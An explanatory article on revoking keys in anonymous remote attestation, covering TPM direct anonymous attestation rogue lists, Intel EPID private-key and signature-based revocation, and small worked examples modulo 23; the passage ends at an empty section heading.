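# Revoking anonymous attestation keys by publishing them, and why the extracted key must first be found

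## How a published secret key revokes an anonymous chip

In remote attestation, a chip convinces a distant party that it is a genuine product of a certain manufacturer and, often, that it runs certain software. A bank may want that assurance before accepting a large transfer, or a company before sending a customer's device the key to an encrypted machine-learning model. In anonymous attestation, the distant party learns that the chip is genuine but not which chip it is.

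If an attacker copies the secret key out of a chip, a program that holds the copy can pass for a genuine chip anywhere. The chip can't be revoked by name, because its signatures don't identify it. The standard remedy is for an authority to put the secret key itself on a list and send the list to everyone who checks signatures, so that they can use the key to recognise anything signed with it.

### The parties

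*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a general model of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that divides the work among several roles. An attester (here, the chip) produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party, such as the bank, acts on the result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can do what it is supposed to do, for example by signing a certificate for a public key whose matching secret key exists only inside the chip. One organisation can fill several roles, and the bank may well do its own verifying.

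Anonymous schemes add an issuer, usually the manufacturer, which gives each genuine chip a membership credential. *DAA for RATS* (2025), an IETF draft, fits such schemes into the same model. The issuer takes the endorser's role and vouches for the public key that verifiers use. A revocation authority, which may also be the issuer, maintains the lists of keys that verifiers should no longer accept.

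An attacker can easily forge a description of a chip's software but cannot sign the forgery without a valid key, as Brickell and Li (2009) point out in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, an article on the anonymous attestation scheme they designed at Intel. The chip therefore has to guard the key even from its owner. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone user, who must not be able to extract the key because anyone who has it can forge evidence.

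### One key for every chip, or one certificate each

The simplest way to make chips anonymous is to put the same secret key in all of them, so that a signature doesn't reveal which chip made it. *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (Camenisch, 2004) considers this design for the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in laptops and desktops. It rejects the design because once an attacker has extracted the key from one module and published it, verifiers can no longer tell real modules from fake ones. If verifiers stopped accepting the key, they would also reject every honest module.

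A milder version of the design gives one key to each batch of devices. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for logging in with hardware devices, has used such "group" keys in its basic form of attestation. Extracting one key then affects only its batch, but withdrawing trust from the key still affects every device that has it. The larger the batch, the greater the harm.

At the other extreme, the manufacturer gives each chip its own key pair and certificate. The authority can then easily revoke one chip by naming its certificate, without knowing the secret key or affecting other chips. But this harms privacy because the chip shows the same certificate to everybody. Brickell and Li note that a verifier can use the certificate to trace the device and everything it attests to. Two verifiers who compare records can follow one machine, and usually one person, from service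 to service.

The TPM's designers first adopted an intermediary, a "privacy certification authority" that knows every module's permanent key and issues a fresh certificate for each use, so the verifier never sees the permanent key. This works in principle, but Camenisch objects that the authority must take part in every transaction and yet be as secure as one that normally stays offline. He also objects that it can undo the anonymity if it colludes with a verifier or leaks its records, and adds that it was unclear who would want to run such a service.

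### Many secret keys under one public key

Cryptographers already had a more promising tool, the group signature. A group has a single public key but many secret keys, one for each member. Anyone with the public key can check that some member of the group made a signature, but cannot find out which one. In the original form of the idea, however, a signature can be "opened" if necessary to reveal who made it. Revocation could then work by opening the suspicious signature and expelling its maker.

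Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), the scheme included in version 1.2 of the TPM specification, keeps the single public key but drops opening, the ability to trace a signature to its signer. Camenisch describes it as a group signature scheme that nobody can open, with a separate mechanism for detecting extracted keys. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's extension of DAA, also drops opening. In their slides *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, Brickell and Li call this the main difference from group signatures, since nobody, including the issuer, can trace a signature to its signer.

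The scheme deliberately gives no authority the power to open signatures. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), which introduced the scheme, argues that such an authority could learn which user made which signature without the user noticing. If no one has that power, users who check the revocation lists and do not find their own chip can be sure that nobody is tracing it. Brickell and Li acknowledge that without opening, it is much harder to revoke whoever made a given signature.

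When a chip joins the group, it picks a secret number *f*, and the issuer signs *f* "blind", producing a valid credential on the number without seeing it. The issuer knows which physical chip it is dealing with at that moment, so there may well be a record of when that chip joined. But no copy of *f* exists outside the chip, and the manufacturer has no database of secret keys to lose, sell or hand over.

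### The tag

How can a verifier recognise a signature from a particular key if it cannot tell who signed? The answer is a pair of numbers in each signature, the tag. To sign, the chip chooses a base *B*, computes

K = B^f

and includes the pair (*B*, *K*). The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group, which has nothing to do with the group of chips: it is a finite set of elements that one can multiply together without ever leaving the set. Multiplying *B* by itself *f* times is quick even when *f* is enormous, because repeated squaring gets there in a few hundred steps. Going backwards, from *B* and *K* to *f*, is the discrete logarithm problem. For well-chosen groups nobody knows a practical way to solve it, and this is why a chip can hand out *K* without handing out *f*.

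A cheat cannot avoid recognition by putting a random *K* in the signature, because the signature also contains a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier of a statement and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the signer holds the issuer's credential on some secret number and that the same number is the exponent in *K*. A clone, meaning a second chip or a program that signs with an extracted key, can produce a valid proof only by using the *f* it copied, so the exponent in *K* is *f* whatever *B* it chooses.

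In the most private setting, the chip draws a new *B* at random for every signature. (It can also derive *B* from an agreed text, a basename, in which case *K* repeats and a verifier can count the repeats.) With random bases, an observer who sees two tags, (*B*, *K*) and (*B′*, *K′*), cannot tell whether one chip made both. This guarantee requires a stronger assumption than the difficulty of finding *f*. Brickell and Li, in their 2010 paper *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, state it as the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Given *g*, *g^a*, *g^b* and a fourth element, no efficient procedure can tell whether the fourth element is *g^(ab)* or *g^c* for an unrelated random *c*. To apply this to tags, let *g* be the first base *B*, let *a* be the secret *f*, and write the second base *B′* as *B^b*. If the same chip made both tags, *K′*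 equals *B^(fb)*. If another chip made the second, *K′* is *B* raised to some unrelated power. Linking the two signatures therefore means solving the problem that is assumed to be infeasible.

The assumption does not apply to someone who has *f*, who can easily check whether a signature's tag (*B*, *K*) was made with it by testing whether *B^f* equals *K*. Revocation uses this test. When the revocation authority obtains an extracted key, it adds the key's *f* to the private-key revocation list and distributes the list to all verifiers. A verifier who receives a signature first checks the proof, then computes *B^f′* for every listed *f′* and rejects the signature if any result equals *K*.

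The chip plays no part in the test and does not receive the list. The verifier does the computation, which takes one exponentiation for each listed key, according to Brickell and Li's slides. A list of a million keys would be slow to check, but Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare, because a chip that changes owners or is stolen is still genuine and can stay in the group. A key goes on the list only after someone extracts it from the hardware, which they assumed would take a physical attack.

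### A worked example modulo 23

Small numbers make the test easy to follow. Take the whole numbers from 1 to 22 and multiply them modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 3 then run through eleven different values and start again:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 23 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |

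These eleven values form a group of order 11, and all the bases and tags below come from it.

Suppose a chip has the secret *f* = 7. It signs once with the base 3 and computes 3^7 = 2187, which leaves the remainder *K* = 2 when divided by 23. Later it signs with the base 4 and computes 4^7 = 16384, which leaves *K* = 8. The two tags, (3, 2) and (4, 8), have no number in common.

Now an attacker extracts the 7 and posts it on the internet. The revocation authority already has another published key, 5, on its list, so the list becomes {5, 7}. Elsewhere a second attacker has extracted the key 9 from another chip and told no one. A clone signs with it, using the base 3, and gets *K* = 18. This is what a verifier computes for the three signatures:

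| Signer | Tag (B, K) | B^5 | B^7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 7, first signature | (3, 2) | 13 | 2 | Reject |
| Key 7, second signature | (4, 8) | 12 | 8 | Reject |
| Clone with key 9 | (3, 18) | 13 | 2 | Accept |

With the single entry 7, the verifier can identify both signatures from that key, even though their tags look unrelated, and any later one, whatever the base. The list does not help against the clone, because the clone's key, 9, is not on it. The verifier has no reason to suspect the clone's signature, since the issuer did give a credential to the number 9 and the proof is valid.

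The test also never flags a chip whose key is not listed. The order of the group, 11, is prime, so two different exponents below 11 always give different powers of the same base, unless the base is 1. With *B* = 1, every key gives *K* = 1, and the tag would match every listed key. The FIDO Alliance's version of the scheme requires verifiers to refuse such a base before they do anything else with the signature. *K* identifies a key only in combination with its *B*. In this group, 13 is both the fifth power of 3 and the ninth power of 4, so a verifier who kept a list of bad *K* values instead of bad exponents would confuse the keys 5 and 9.

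The group in the example is unrealistically small. With only eleven possible exponents, the authority could take the clone's tag (3, 18), search the table of powers for 18, and read off the secret 9. Real groups are too large to search this way. For example, one of the curves in the FIDO Alliance's specification has an order 78 digits long. This size prevents a snooper from computing an honest chip's key, but it also prevents the authority from computing a clone's.

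Suppose instead that someone finds the key 9 and the authority adds it to the list. The clone's next signature fails, and its old ones can fail too, because a verifier who has kept the tag (3, 18) can test it again and find that 3^9 leaves 18. Brickell and Li confirm that a verifier can check an old signature against any later version of the private-key list, which helps in working out what a clone did before anyone noticed it. Listing a key also strips the anonymity from everything the key ever signed, including what the original chip signed for its rightful owner before the attack. Brickell and Li describe this loss of privacy as an intentional penalty on the revoked platform, which seems hard on an owner whose chip was broken into by somebody else. The chip itself also stops working for attestation, since its signatures and the clone's come from the same *f* and fail the same test.

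Brickell and Li's formal definition of anonymity has to allow for the revocation test. It uses a game in which an adversary, who may also act as the issuer, names two chips and a message. A challenger tosses a coin to choose one of the chips and signs the message with it, and the adversary guesses which chip signed. The scheme is anonymous if no efficient adversary guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. The rules forbid the adversary to obtain either chip's secret key, *f*, since with one of the keys it could run the revocation test and win every time.

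### Extraction and recovery

In key extraction, an attacker copies a secret key out of a chip. Key recovery happens when the revocation authority obtains an extracted key. The list test depends on recovery, which does not automatically follow extraction. In the example, the 7 and the 9 were both extracted, but the authority recovered only the 7.

Revocation is easy when the attacker publishes the key, because the authority can read it like everyone else and check that it is real. Camenisch observes that when a TPM's secret appears together with its credential, anyone can check the issuer's signature on the secret. He therefore thinks the list of revoked keys needs no official certification.

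To revoke a chip's key, the authority must put the chip's secret, *f*, on a list, and without publication it has little means of learning *f*. It cannot compute *f* from a signature because of the discrete logarithm problem, and it cannot identify the chip because nobody can open the signature. Even knowing the chip's identity would not be enough. A manufacturer might learn from a laboratory's invoice or a confession which chip an attacker took apart, and could then revoke an ordinary certificate. But in DAA, as Brickell and Li point out in their 2007 paper, the issuer saw the chip's identity when the chip joined but never learned its secret, and so cannot revoke the key it issued.

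The 2010 paper concludes that DAA cannot revoke a chip's key if an attacker obtains it and never publishes it, at least when chips use random bases. EPID partly addresses this with signature-based revocation, which makes later signers prove that they did not produce a given signature, but someone must first find a signature whose key should be revoked.

How much the gap matters depends on what the attacker does. Brickell and Li concede that a key an attacker extracts and never uses will probably stay valid forever, but they reply that it does no damage, which seems right for that case. A published key does damage only until it is added to the revocation list. The bad case is an attacker who uses the key and keeps it secret. How common this is depends partly on whether attackers want fame, which leads them to publish the key, or continued access, which leads them not to.

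The security proofs do not cover a key that has been extracted but not yet revoked. In Brickell and Li's definition of unforgeability, the adversary may corrupt any number of chips and collect their keys. It wins if it then produces a new valid signature, but only if the authority has already revoked every corrupted chip, by listing either its key or one of its signatures. A signature made with an extracted key that has not been revoked is therefore not a forgery, and the clone with the key 9 could go on signing indefinitely without contradicting the theorem.

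## The rogue list in TPM direct anonymous attestation

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification, planned how to catch cloned modules before it had anonymous attestation. The literature calls these clones rogue TPMs and a list of extracted keys a rogue list. At first, the privacy certification authority, or Privacy CA, was responsible for catching clones. According to Ge and Tate's *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, the Privacy CA dates from version 1.1 of the specification and direct anonymous attestation (DAA) from version 1.2. The Privacy CA could detect a clone in two ways, one of which worked even if nobody ever recovered the extracted key.

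### What the Privacy CA could see

Each TPM has a permanent RSA key pair called the endorsement key, and the Privacy CA keeps a list of the public endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. To attest, a TPM generates another key pair, called an attestation identity key, and sends the public half to the Privacy CA with proof that it holds its endorsement key. If the endorsement key is on the list, the Privacy CA issues a certificate for the identity key.

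Suppose an attacker extracts one endorsement key and runs a thousand clones with it. Camenisch explains that if the secret key is found, the Privacy CA can compute the matching public key and remove it from the list. Even if the secret key is never found, all thousand clones have to request certificates under the same endorsement key, so the Privacy CA can refuse a module that asks implausibly often. Camenisch expects operators to set the threshold as a matter of risk management.

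Since the list consisted of public keys, the Privacy CA could also remove a module it knew an attacker had opened, without learning any secret. All of this worked because the Privacy CA recognised the module at every request, which also made the CA a threat to privacy.

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen designed DAA in 2004 to remove the Privacy CA from the transaction. A module gets its credential from an issuer once and can then sign for any verifier without help. But no party now sees every request, so each verifier has to do its own detection using the tag in the signature.

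### Joining the group

A TPM is a small chip with little computing power, so DAA gives much of the work to the host, the computer that contains the TPM. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, argues that this does not reduce privacy, because a corrupt host could reveal the TPM's identity anyway by adding an identifier to every message. But the host must not be able to attest without the TPM, so the secret *f* stays inside the TPM.

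The TPM computes *f* from a secret seed, the issuer's public key and a counter. The result is 208 bits long, and the TPM cuts it into two halves of 104 bits, *f0* and *f1*, so that

f = f0 + f1·2^104

In decimal, this is like splitting 5731 into 31 and 57 and recovering it as 31 + 57·100. The split is only for efficiency. The issuer's signature scheme requires a prime longer than any number it signs, so signing shorter numbers allows a smaller prime.

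Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, set out how the module joins:

1. The TPM sends the issuer two numbers. One of them, *U*, hides *f0* and *f1* behind a random blinding number *v′*. The other is a tag value, N_I = ζ_I^f, on a base ζ_I that the host computes from the issuer's name.
2. The issuer encrypts a random number with the module's public endorsement key. The module decrypts it and returns a hash of *U* and the number, which shows that *U* came from that module.
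3. The issuer tests N_I against every key on the rogue list and checks whether it has seen N_I before.
4. The TPM proves in zero knowledge that *U* and N_I contain the same *f0* and *f1*.
5. The issuer signs *U* without seeing what is inside. It also proves to the host that it formed the signature correctly, since a malformed one could make the module traceable.

The issuer's public key contains a modulus *n*, the product of two secret primes, and four further numbers *R0*, *R1*, *S* and *Z*. The TPM computes

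U = R0^f0 · R1^f1 · S^v′ (mod n)

and the issuer picks a prime *e* and a random *v″* and answers with

A = (Z / (U · S^v″))^(1/e) (mod n)

Taking this root is easy for someone who knows the factors of *n* and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for everybody else. The TPM adds up *v* = *v′* + *v″*, and the credential (*A*, *e*, *v*) then satisfies

A^e · R0^f0 · R1^f1 · S^v = Z (mod n)

The issuer uses the rogue list before a module has signed anything, refusing a credential to any listed key. However, a module can produce a new *f* by advancing its counter, and a list entry disqualifies only the old one. An attacker who had broken a module completely, including its endorsement key, could therefore join again with a new secret. Camenisch suggests that the issuer may want to limit how many different values of N_I it accepts from one TPM, while reissuing credentials for a value it has accepted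 before.

### Signing, and testing the signature

To sign, the module and its host prove in zero knowledge that they hold numbers *f0*, *f1*, *A*, *e* and *v* that satisfy the last equation. They also send a base ζ and the value

N_V = ζ^(f0 + f1·2^104) (mod Γ)

where Γ is a large prime. This is the tag, with ζ for *B* and N_V for *K*. The signed message may be any data, or it may be an attestation identity key that the TPM has just generated, in which case the DAA signature takes the place of the Privacy CA's certificate.

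For every listed pair, the verifier puts the two halves back together and runs the list test on N_V. Camenisch expected this to take little computation, because the list would be short, the exponents are only about 200 bits long, and known techniques let a verifier check many exponentiations in a batch. Smyth and colleagues point out that if ζ stays the same across signatures, the verifier can compute the values for the whole list once and then look up N_V for each signature.

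The descriptions give much less detail on how a pair gets onto the list. Camenisch's account begins after someone has found a rogue TPM; someone then reads out *f0* and *f1* and lists them. Ge and Tate also begin with a broken TPM that somebody has discovered and identified by its endorsement key, and then have its secrets published. Neither account explains how to discover such a TPM or how the authority extracts secrets from a chip designed to keep them in. Extraction would be easy if investigators had seized a computer running a clone as ordinary software, because the key would be in memory. If an attacker opens a module and keeps both it and the clones out of reach, investigators have nothing from which to read the key.

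### A list that needs no certifying body

If somebody posts five numbers on a mailing list and claims that they are the *f0*, *f1*, *A*, *e* and *v* of a broken TPM, anyone can put them into the credential equation and check whether the result is *Z*. A match means that the issuer gave a credential to this secret, because nobody else could have computed *A*. Camenisch therefore thinks the list needs no official certification, and Smyth and colleagues agree.

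This check keeps pranksters from adding made-up numbers to the list. It also protects honest owners, because a competitor or censor who wants to shut out a particular module must first break it to learn its secret.

But the check needs the complete credential. The host stores *A* and *e*, and the TPM holds *v*, so someone who has only *f0* and *f1* cannot verify the equation. They can still test the secret against old signatures. If ζ^f equals N_V in a signature with a valid proof, then *f* belongs to a real member of the group.

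A more serious limit is that a verifier can check every entry on its list without knowing whether any are missing. Smyth and colleagues describe sending the extracted secret and its credential to all potential issuers and verifiers. But without a certifying body, no one is specifically responsible for sending them, and two verifiers may well hold different lists.

### Counting tags when nobody has the key

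DAA also has a version of the Privacy CA's request count. A verifier can require the host to compute the base ζ by hashing a basename, such as the verifier's own name, instead of letting the platform choose ζ at random. A module then sends that verifier the same N_V on every visit. If an attacker has copied one key into many clones, they all send the same N_V, and the verifier sees it suspiciously often.

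In the small group from the earlier example, the powers of 3 modulo 23, suppose a website's basename gives the base 3 and fifty clones share the unrecovered key 9. Each clone sends 3^9 mod 23 = 18. The website doesn't know the key, but it receives 18 fifty times on a day when ordinary users turn up once or twice, so it can refuse 18 from then on. If the website then changes its basename and the new base is 4, the clones send 4^9 mod 23 = 13, and the website has to start counting again. It also has to drop its ban on 18, because under the base 4 that is the tag value of an unrelated chip with the key 3.

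In *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Finney (2006) expected there to be both a global blacklist of private keys that people had extracted from TPMs and published, and each site's own blacklist of tag values it considered overused.

| | Global list of keys | A site's list of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The secret f | The value ζ^f for the site's own ζ |
| Reason for listing | Somebody finds or publishes the key | The same value arrives too often |
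| Reach | Every verifier, whatever the base | One site, until it changes ζ |
| How an attacker stays off it | Keep the key secret | Sign sparingly at each site |

Only the local list can block a key that the attacker keeps secret, but it detects heavy use and can't detect the extraction itself. Smyth and colleagues give the example of a verifier that accepts a given value ten times a day. An attacker who knows the limit can stay within it. With 500 sites that each use their own basename, one extracted key would still yield 5,000 accepted signatures a day, indefinitely. The sites can't pool their observations, because the values that one key produces under different bases look unrelated. If a site does block the value, the owner of the original chip also loses access, because that chip sends the same value as the clones.

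### What repeat counting costs honest users

A fixed basename also makes every honest user recognisable. The verifier doesn't learn which TPM is visiting, but it can tell when the same one returns and build up a profile. Camenisch considers DAA worse than the Privacy CA in this respect, because a Privacy CA user could get a new certificate for each transaction, and a verifier could then link the transactions only by colluding with the CA.

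How much the verifier can link depends on how often it changes the basename. Ge and Tate suggest using the server's name followed by the date, which limits linking to a single day. A basename that never changes gives each module a permanent pseudonym, while a random base gives full anonymity but makes counting impossible. Each change of basename also resets the count, as it did for the website above, so a verifier that wants to catch slow misuse has to link its honest users for longer.

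Two services that share a basename can compare the values they receive and recognize a module that has used both. Smyth and colleagues complain that DAA doesn't specify how to create basenames or how a user can find out who else uses the same one.

A worse case arose in the original scheme when an issuer and a verifier used the same basename. The host computed the base for joining and the base for signing in the same way, so the two bases were the same, and so were N_I and N_V. The issuer knew which module had sent N_I, so it could identify the signer of every signature made under that basename. This could easily happen by accident, for example at an online service that registers its users and then also verifies them. The repair is to put a 0 in front of the name before hashing it for joining and a 1 for signing, which changes only the host's software. The flaw would have let an issuer find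 out whose key a clone was using, but only by exposing every honest user of the same service.

### One-time frequency certificates

Camenisch's 2004 paper proposes having a separate party count a platform's signatures, to keep the service from building a profile of the platform. The platform first signs for the counting party with a fixed basename. The counting party tests the tag against the rogue list and checks how often it has seen that tag recently. If both checks pass, it issues a single-use anonymous certificate. The platform later presents this certificate to the service with a new DAA signature on a random base.

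The scheme must prevent anyone from linking a certificate's issue to its use, using it twice, or passing it on. To prevent linking, the counting party signs the certificate blind. The certificate contains a hash of the service's name and a random string, and the service refuses any string it has seen before. To prevent transfers, the issuer signs an additional number, unique to each TPM, into the TPM's credential, and the counting party signs the same number into the certificate without seeing it. The platform proves to the service that the two numbers match without revealing them. The TPM does nothing new, so the scheme runs on unmodified TPM 1.2 chips.

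Camenisch calls the counting party a Privacy CA, but users no longer have to trust it. Even if it colludes with the issuer and all the services, they can link only a module's requests for certificates from the same counting party. The service can do the counting itself. But users have to wait between getting a certificate and using it, or the timing will link the two.

The certificates limit how much clones can do with a key that nobody has recovered. All copies of the key share one allowance, but the counting party keeps serving them as long as they stay within it. There is a strong reason to put an expiry date on these single-use certificates, though Camenisch sees none. In his protocol the counting party checks the rogue list and the service doesn't, so an attacker could save up certificates and keep using them after somebody had recovered and listed the key. An expiry date would limit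 how long the attacker could do this.

### What changed with TPM 2.0

In TPM 2.0, the TCG moved DAA from RSA to elliptic curves, which are more efficient. The tag is still a base raised to the module's secret. A TPM 1.2 chip accepted that base from the host, but a TPM 2.0 chip accepts the basename and hashes it into a base itself.

The designers made this change because a host that can choose the base freely can make the chip raise any element to the power of the secret *f*. This is dangerous even if the host never sees *f*. Suppose malware takes over a computer and finds an old anonymous signature with the tag (*B*, *K*). It can pass *B* to the chip, get *B^f* back and compare it with *K*. This is the rogue-list test, run without the key, and it can identify every signature the computer ever made. The chip's answers also make *f* easier to compute. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch,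 Chen and colleagues, reports that these answers can cut the strength of a typical 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85.

TPM 2.0 closed this hole for the tag, but left it open for another group element that the signing commands took from the host. In 2017, Camenisch and colleagues proposed making the chip hash a basename there as well. For anonymous signatures, the platform uses a new basename each time. Their scheme also prefixes the hash input with 0 for joining and 1 for signing, as Smyth and colleagues had recommended.

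The 2017 scheme also changes what has to go on the list. The secret behind the tag is the sum of a number in the TPM and a number from the host, so that a subverted chip can't expose its user. The verifier tests signatures against listed sums, so somebody who recovers only the chip's number can't recognise the clone's signatures without also finding the host's number. When the 2017 paper was published, the TCG had already adopted some of its changes for the next revision of TPM 2.0 and was still reviewing the others.

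An issuer can also revoke keys without a list of secrets, by rekeying. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) summarises Chen and Li's review of revocation for TPM 2.0, which covers both rekeying and lists held by verifiers. The issuer regularly replaces its public key, and only modules in good standing can update their credentials to match. This might revoke a key even if nobody has found the extracted copy. If modules have to prove possession of their endorsement keys to update, as they do to join, an issuer that knows which module an attacker opened can refuse to update it, and the clones' credential becomes useless once the old public key is replaced. The issuer still has to identify the module by some means other than its signatures, and every honest module has to return for a new credential.

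### Whether anyone ran a rogue list

Finney wrote in 2006 that nobody had deployed any of these systems. Computers with TPMs were on sale, but the infrastructure the TCG envisaged for them did not exist, and he didn't think anyone had worked out how the blacklist would operate. In 2017, Camenisch and colleagues wrote that DAA was in millions of chips. But they don't name a rogue list that anyone operated in public, or a TPM whose key ended up on one, and neither do Smyth and colleagues, Ge and Tate, or Shepherd and colleagues. This is weak evidence that no rogue list was in use, since a company could have kept one for its own servers without telling researchers.

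## Intel EPID's private-key revocation list

The rogue list doesn't help against an attacker who extracts a TPM's key and keeps it secret. Three years after helping to design direct anonymous attestation (DAA), Ernie Brickell worked on this problem with Jiangtao Li at Intel. Their scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), keeps the list of extracted keys and adds a second list for revoking keys that nobody has recovered. Intel says in an article for developers that it distributed more than 4.5 billion EPID keys between 2008 and 2016.

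### A copying program that doesn't contain the key

In their 2007 paper, Brickell and Li object that DAA makes verifiers choose between privacy and revocation. With random bases, verifiers can't revoke a key that an attacker keeps secret. With basenames, each verifier can block such a key only for itself, and privacy advocates disliked basenames.

The 2010 paper by Brickell and Li gives an example of why an attacker might never publish an extracted attestation key. Suppose a server gives a different content key, which decrypts protected films, to each device that proves it is genuine with an EPID signature. An attacker extracts one device's attestation key, uses it to request a content key, and builds the content key into a disc-copying program that anyone can download. Investigators who take the program apart find the content key but not the attestation key, which the program doesn't need.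 The attacker still has the attestation key and can use it to request another content key when the film companies block the first.

The server gave that content key to only one requester, so it can look up the request and the signature that came with it. The authority then has a signature made with the extracted key, though not the key itself. EPID lets the authority revoke the key using that signature, which DAA with random bases would not allow.

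The copying program can be traced to a particular request only because the server kept its old signatures and gave devices different content keys.

### The equation an extracted key must satisfy

The 2010 version of EPID uses a pairing, a function *e* that takes one element from each of two groups and returns an element of a third. Its useful property is that exponents multiply:

e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab)

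An exponent can therefore move from one side to the other, since e(u^a, v) equals e(u, v^a). The issuer picks a secret number γ and publishes *w* = *g2*^γ, together with the fixed elements *g1*, *h1* and *h2* of the first group and *g2* of the second. A chip then joins as follows:

1. The chip picks *f* and *y′* at random and sends C = h1^f · h2^y′, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows both numbers.
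2. The issuer picks *x* and *y″* at random, computes A = (g1 · C · h2^y″)^(1/(x+γ)), and sends back *A*, *x* and *y″*.
3. The chip adds *y* = *y′* + *y″* and stores the key (*A*, *x*, *y*, *f*).

The issuer can't work out *f* from *C*, because for every possible *f*, some *y′* gives the same *C*. The other three numbers, *A*, *x* and *y*, are the issuer's credential on *f*.

By construction, *A* raised to the power *x* + γ gives g1 · h1^f · h2^y. Only the issuer knows γ, so nobody else can raise *A* to that power directly. But anyone can compute g2^x · w, which is *g2* raised to *x* + γ, and let the pairing do the rest:

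e(A, g2^x · w) = e(g1 · h1^f · h2^y, g2)

When somebody submits an extracted key, the revocation authority checks this equation before it puts *f* on the private-key revocation list.

A small example shows how the check catches a false key. Let the groups have order 11, so exponents are taken modulo 11, and let *h1* = *g1*^2, *h2* = *g1*^5 and γ = 3. A chip has *f* = 7 and *y* = 4, and the issuer has chosen *x* = 6. The product g1 · h1^7 · h2^4 is *g1* to the power 1 + 14 + 20 = 35, which equals *g1*^2. The issuer needs an *A* whose ninth power (*x* + γ = 9) is *g1*^2, and *A* = *g1*^10 works because 10 · 9 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Both sides of the equation then equal e(g1, g2)^2. If someone submits the same *A*, *x* and *y* with *f* = 8, the right-hand side becomes e(g1, g2)^4 and the authority rejects the submission.

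In a group this small, the prankster could find γ by trial and error. In a group of the size used in practice, forging a credential for a new *f* without γ would break the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, on which the scheme's unforgeability depends.

The authority needs all four numbers for this check but lists only *f*. Anyone could check a TPM secret published along with its credential, but a verifier who receives this list can't repeat the authority's check and has to trust the authority. A false entry would do little damage, though, because a number picked at random will almost certainly match no chip and only add a little work to each verification.

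### Testing a signature against the list

The tag in an EPID signature is a random *B* and *K* = *B*^*f*, both from a separate group with no pairing that accepts two of the group's own elements. With such a pairing *e*, anyone could take a second tag (*B*′, *K*′) and compare *e*(*B*, *K*′) with *e*(*B*′, *K*). Both equal *e*(*B*, *B*′)^*f* when the same chip made the two tags, so anyone could link the chip's signatures and its anonymity would be lost.

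The chip can't send *A* either, because *A* would identify it. It sends T = A · h2^a instead, with a new random *a* each time, and proves in zero knowledge that *T* hides a credential on the same *f* that appears in *K*. The verifier checks the proof and then tests that

K ≠ B^f′

for every *f′* on the private-key revocation list.

The chip performs four exponentiations to sign, and the verifier performs three and one pairing to check the signature. Each key on the revocation list adds one exponentiation for the verifier, so a list of a thousand keys brings its total to 1,003 exponentiations. The list adds no work for the chip and doesn't lengthen the signature. At a security level comparable to 3072-bit RSA, the signature is 257 bytes long and the key is 129 bytes. The RSA-based scheme of 2007 needed 2,800 bytes for the signature and 670 for the key, with somewhat less security. The size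 difference matters in a chip with little protected storage.

### Revoking a key that nobody has

In signature-based revocation, the authority lists the tag (*Bi*, *Ki*) from a signature that it attributes to an extracted key. Every later signer must then prove in zero knowledge that raising *Bi* to its own *f* does not give *Ki*. The attacker's clone can't prove this because raising *Bi* to its *f* does give *Ki*. Each listed signature adds three exponentiations for the chip and two for the verifier, or two and one respectively if the chip batches its proofs.

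This stops the attacker in the disc-copying case from getting more content keys with that attestation key, but the server still can't tell which other content keys the attacker already has. Suppose the clone with the unrecovered key 9, from the earlier example modulo 23, made three requests with the tags (3, 18), (4, 13) and (2, 6). Investigators use the copying program to identify the first request. After the authority lists (3, 18), the clone's next request fails, but the server can't connect the other two tags with the first, just as it can't connect two tags from an honest chip.

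If someone recovers the 9, the server can go back through its records and test everything:

| Request | Stored tag (B, K) | B^9 | Made with key 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, first request | (3, 18) | 18 | Yes |
| Clone, second request | (4, 13) | 13 | Yes |
| Clone, third request | (2, 6) | 6 | Yes |
| Honest chip with key 7 | (4, 8) | 13 | No |

The server can now block all three content keys without blocking the honest customer's. Brickell and Li note that a verifier can't recheck stored signatures against a later signature list in this way. Each new entry needs a new proof, which only someone who holds the *f* can produce.

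In their 2009 article, Brickell and Li recognise that one extracted key could collect many content keys this way. They suggest that the server link requests so that it issues only one content key per attestation key. A basename allows the same repeat counting in the TPM scheme. Honest devices would stay unlinkable everywhere else.

The signature list also has to reach the chip before it signs, whereas the private-key list goes only to verifiers. Intel used EPID in its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. To check an SGX machine, a company first fetched the current signature list from Intel's attestation service and forwarded it to the machine. According to Intel's *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List (SigRL)*, a valid machine failed attestation if it signed with an altered list, or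 with an empty one when its group included revoked members.

The two lists also require different evidence. Intel's *If You Choose iKGF as Your Issuer* describes the tools that came with its EPID software for requesting revocations. A verifier had to supply the private key to request its revocation, while a request for revocation by signature needed a valid signature and the message that the chip had signed, which a verifier has for every customer it has served. A signature alone doesn't show that anyone extracted the key behind it. The issuer therefore has to judge the other evidence, such as the content key in the copying program, and a mistake would shut out an honest chip.

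### What the owner of a listed chip loses

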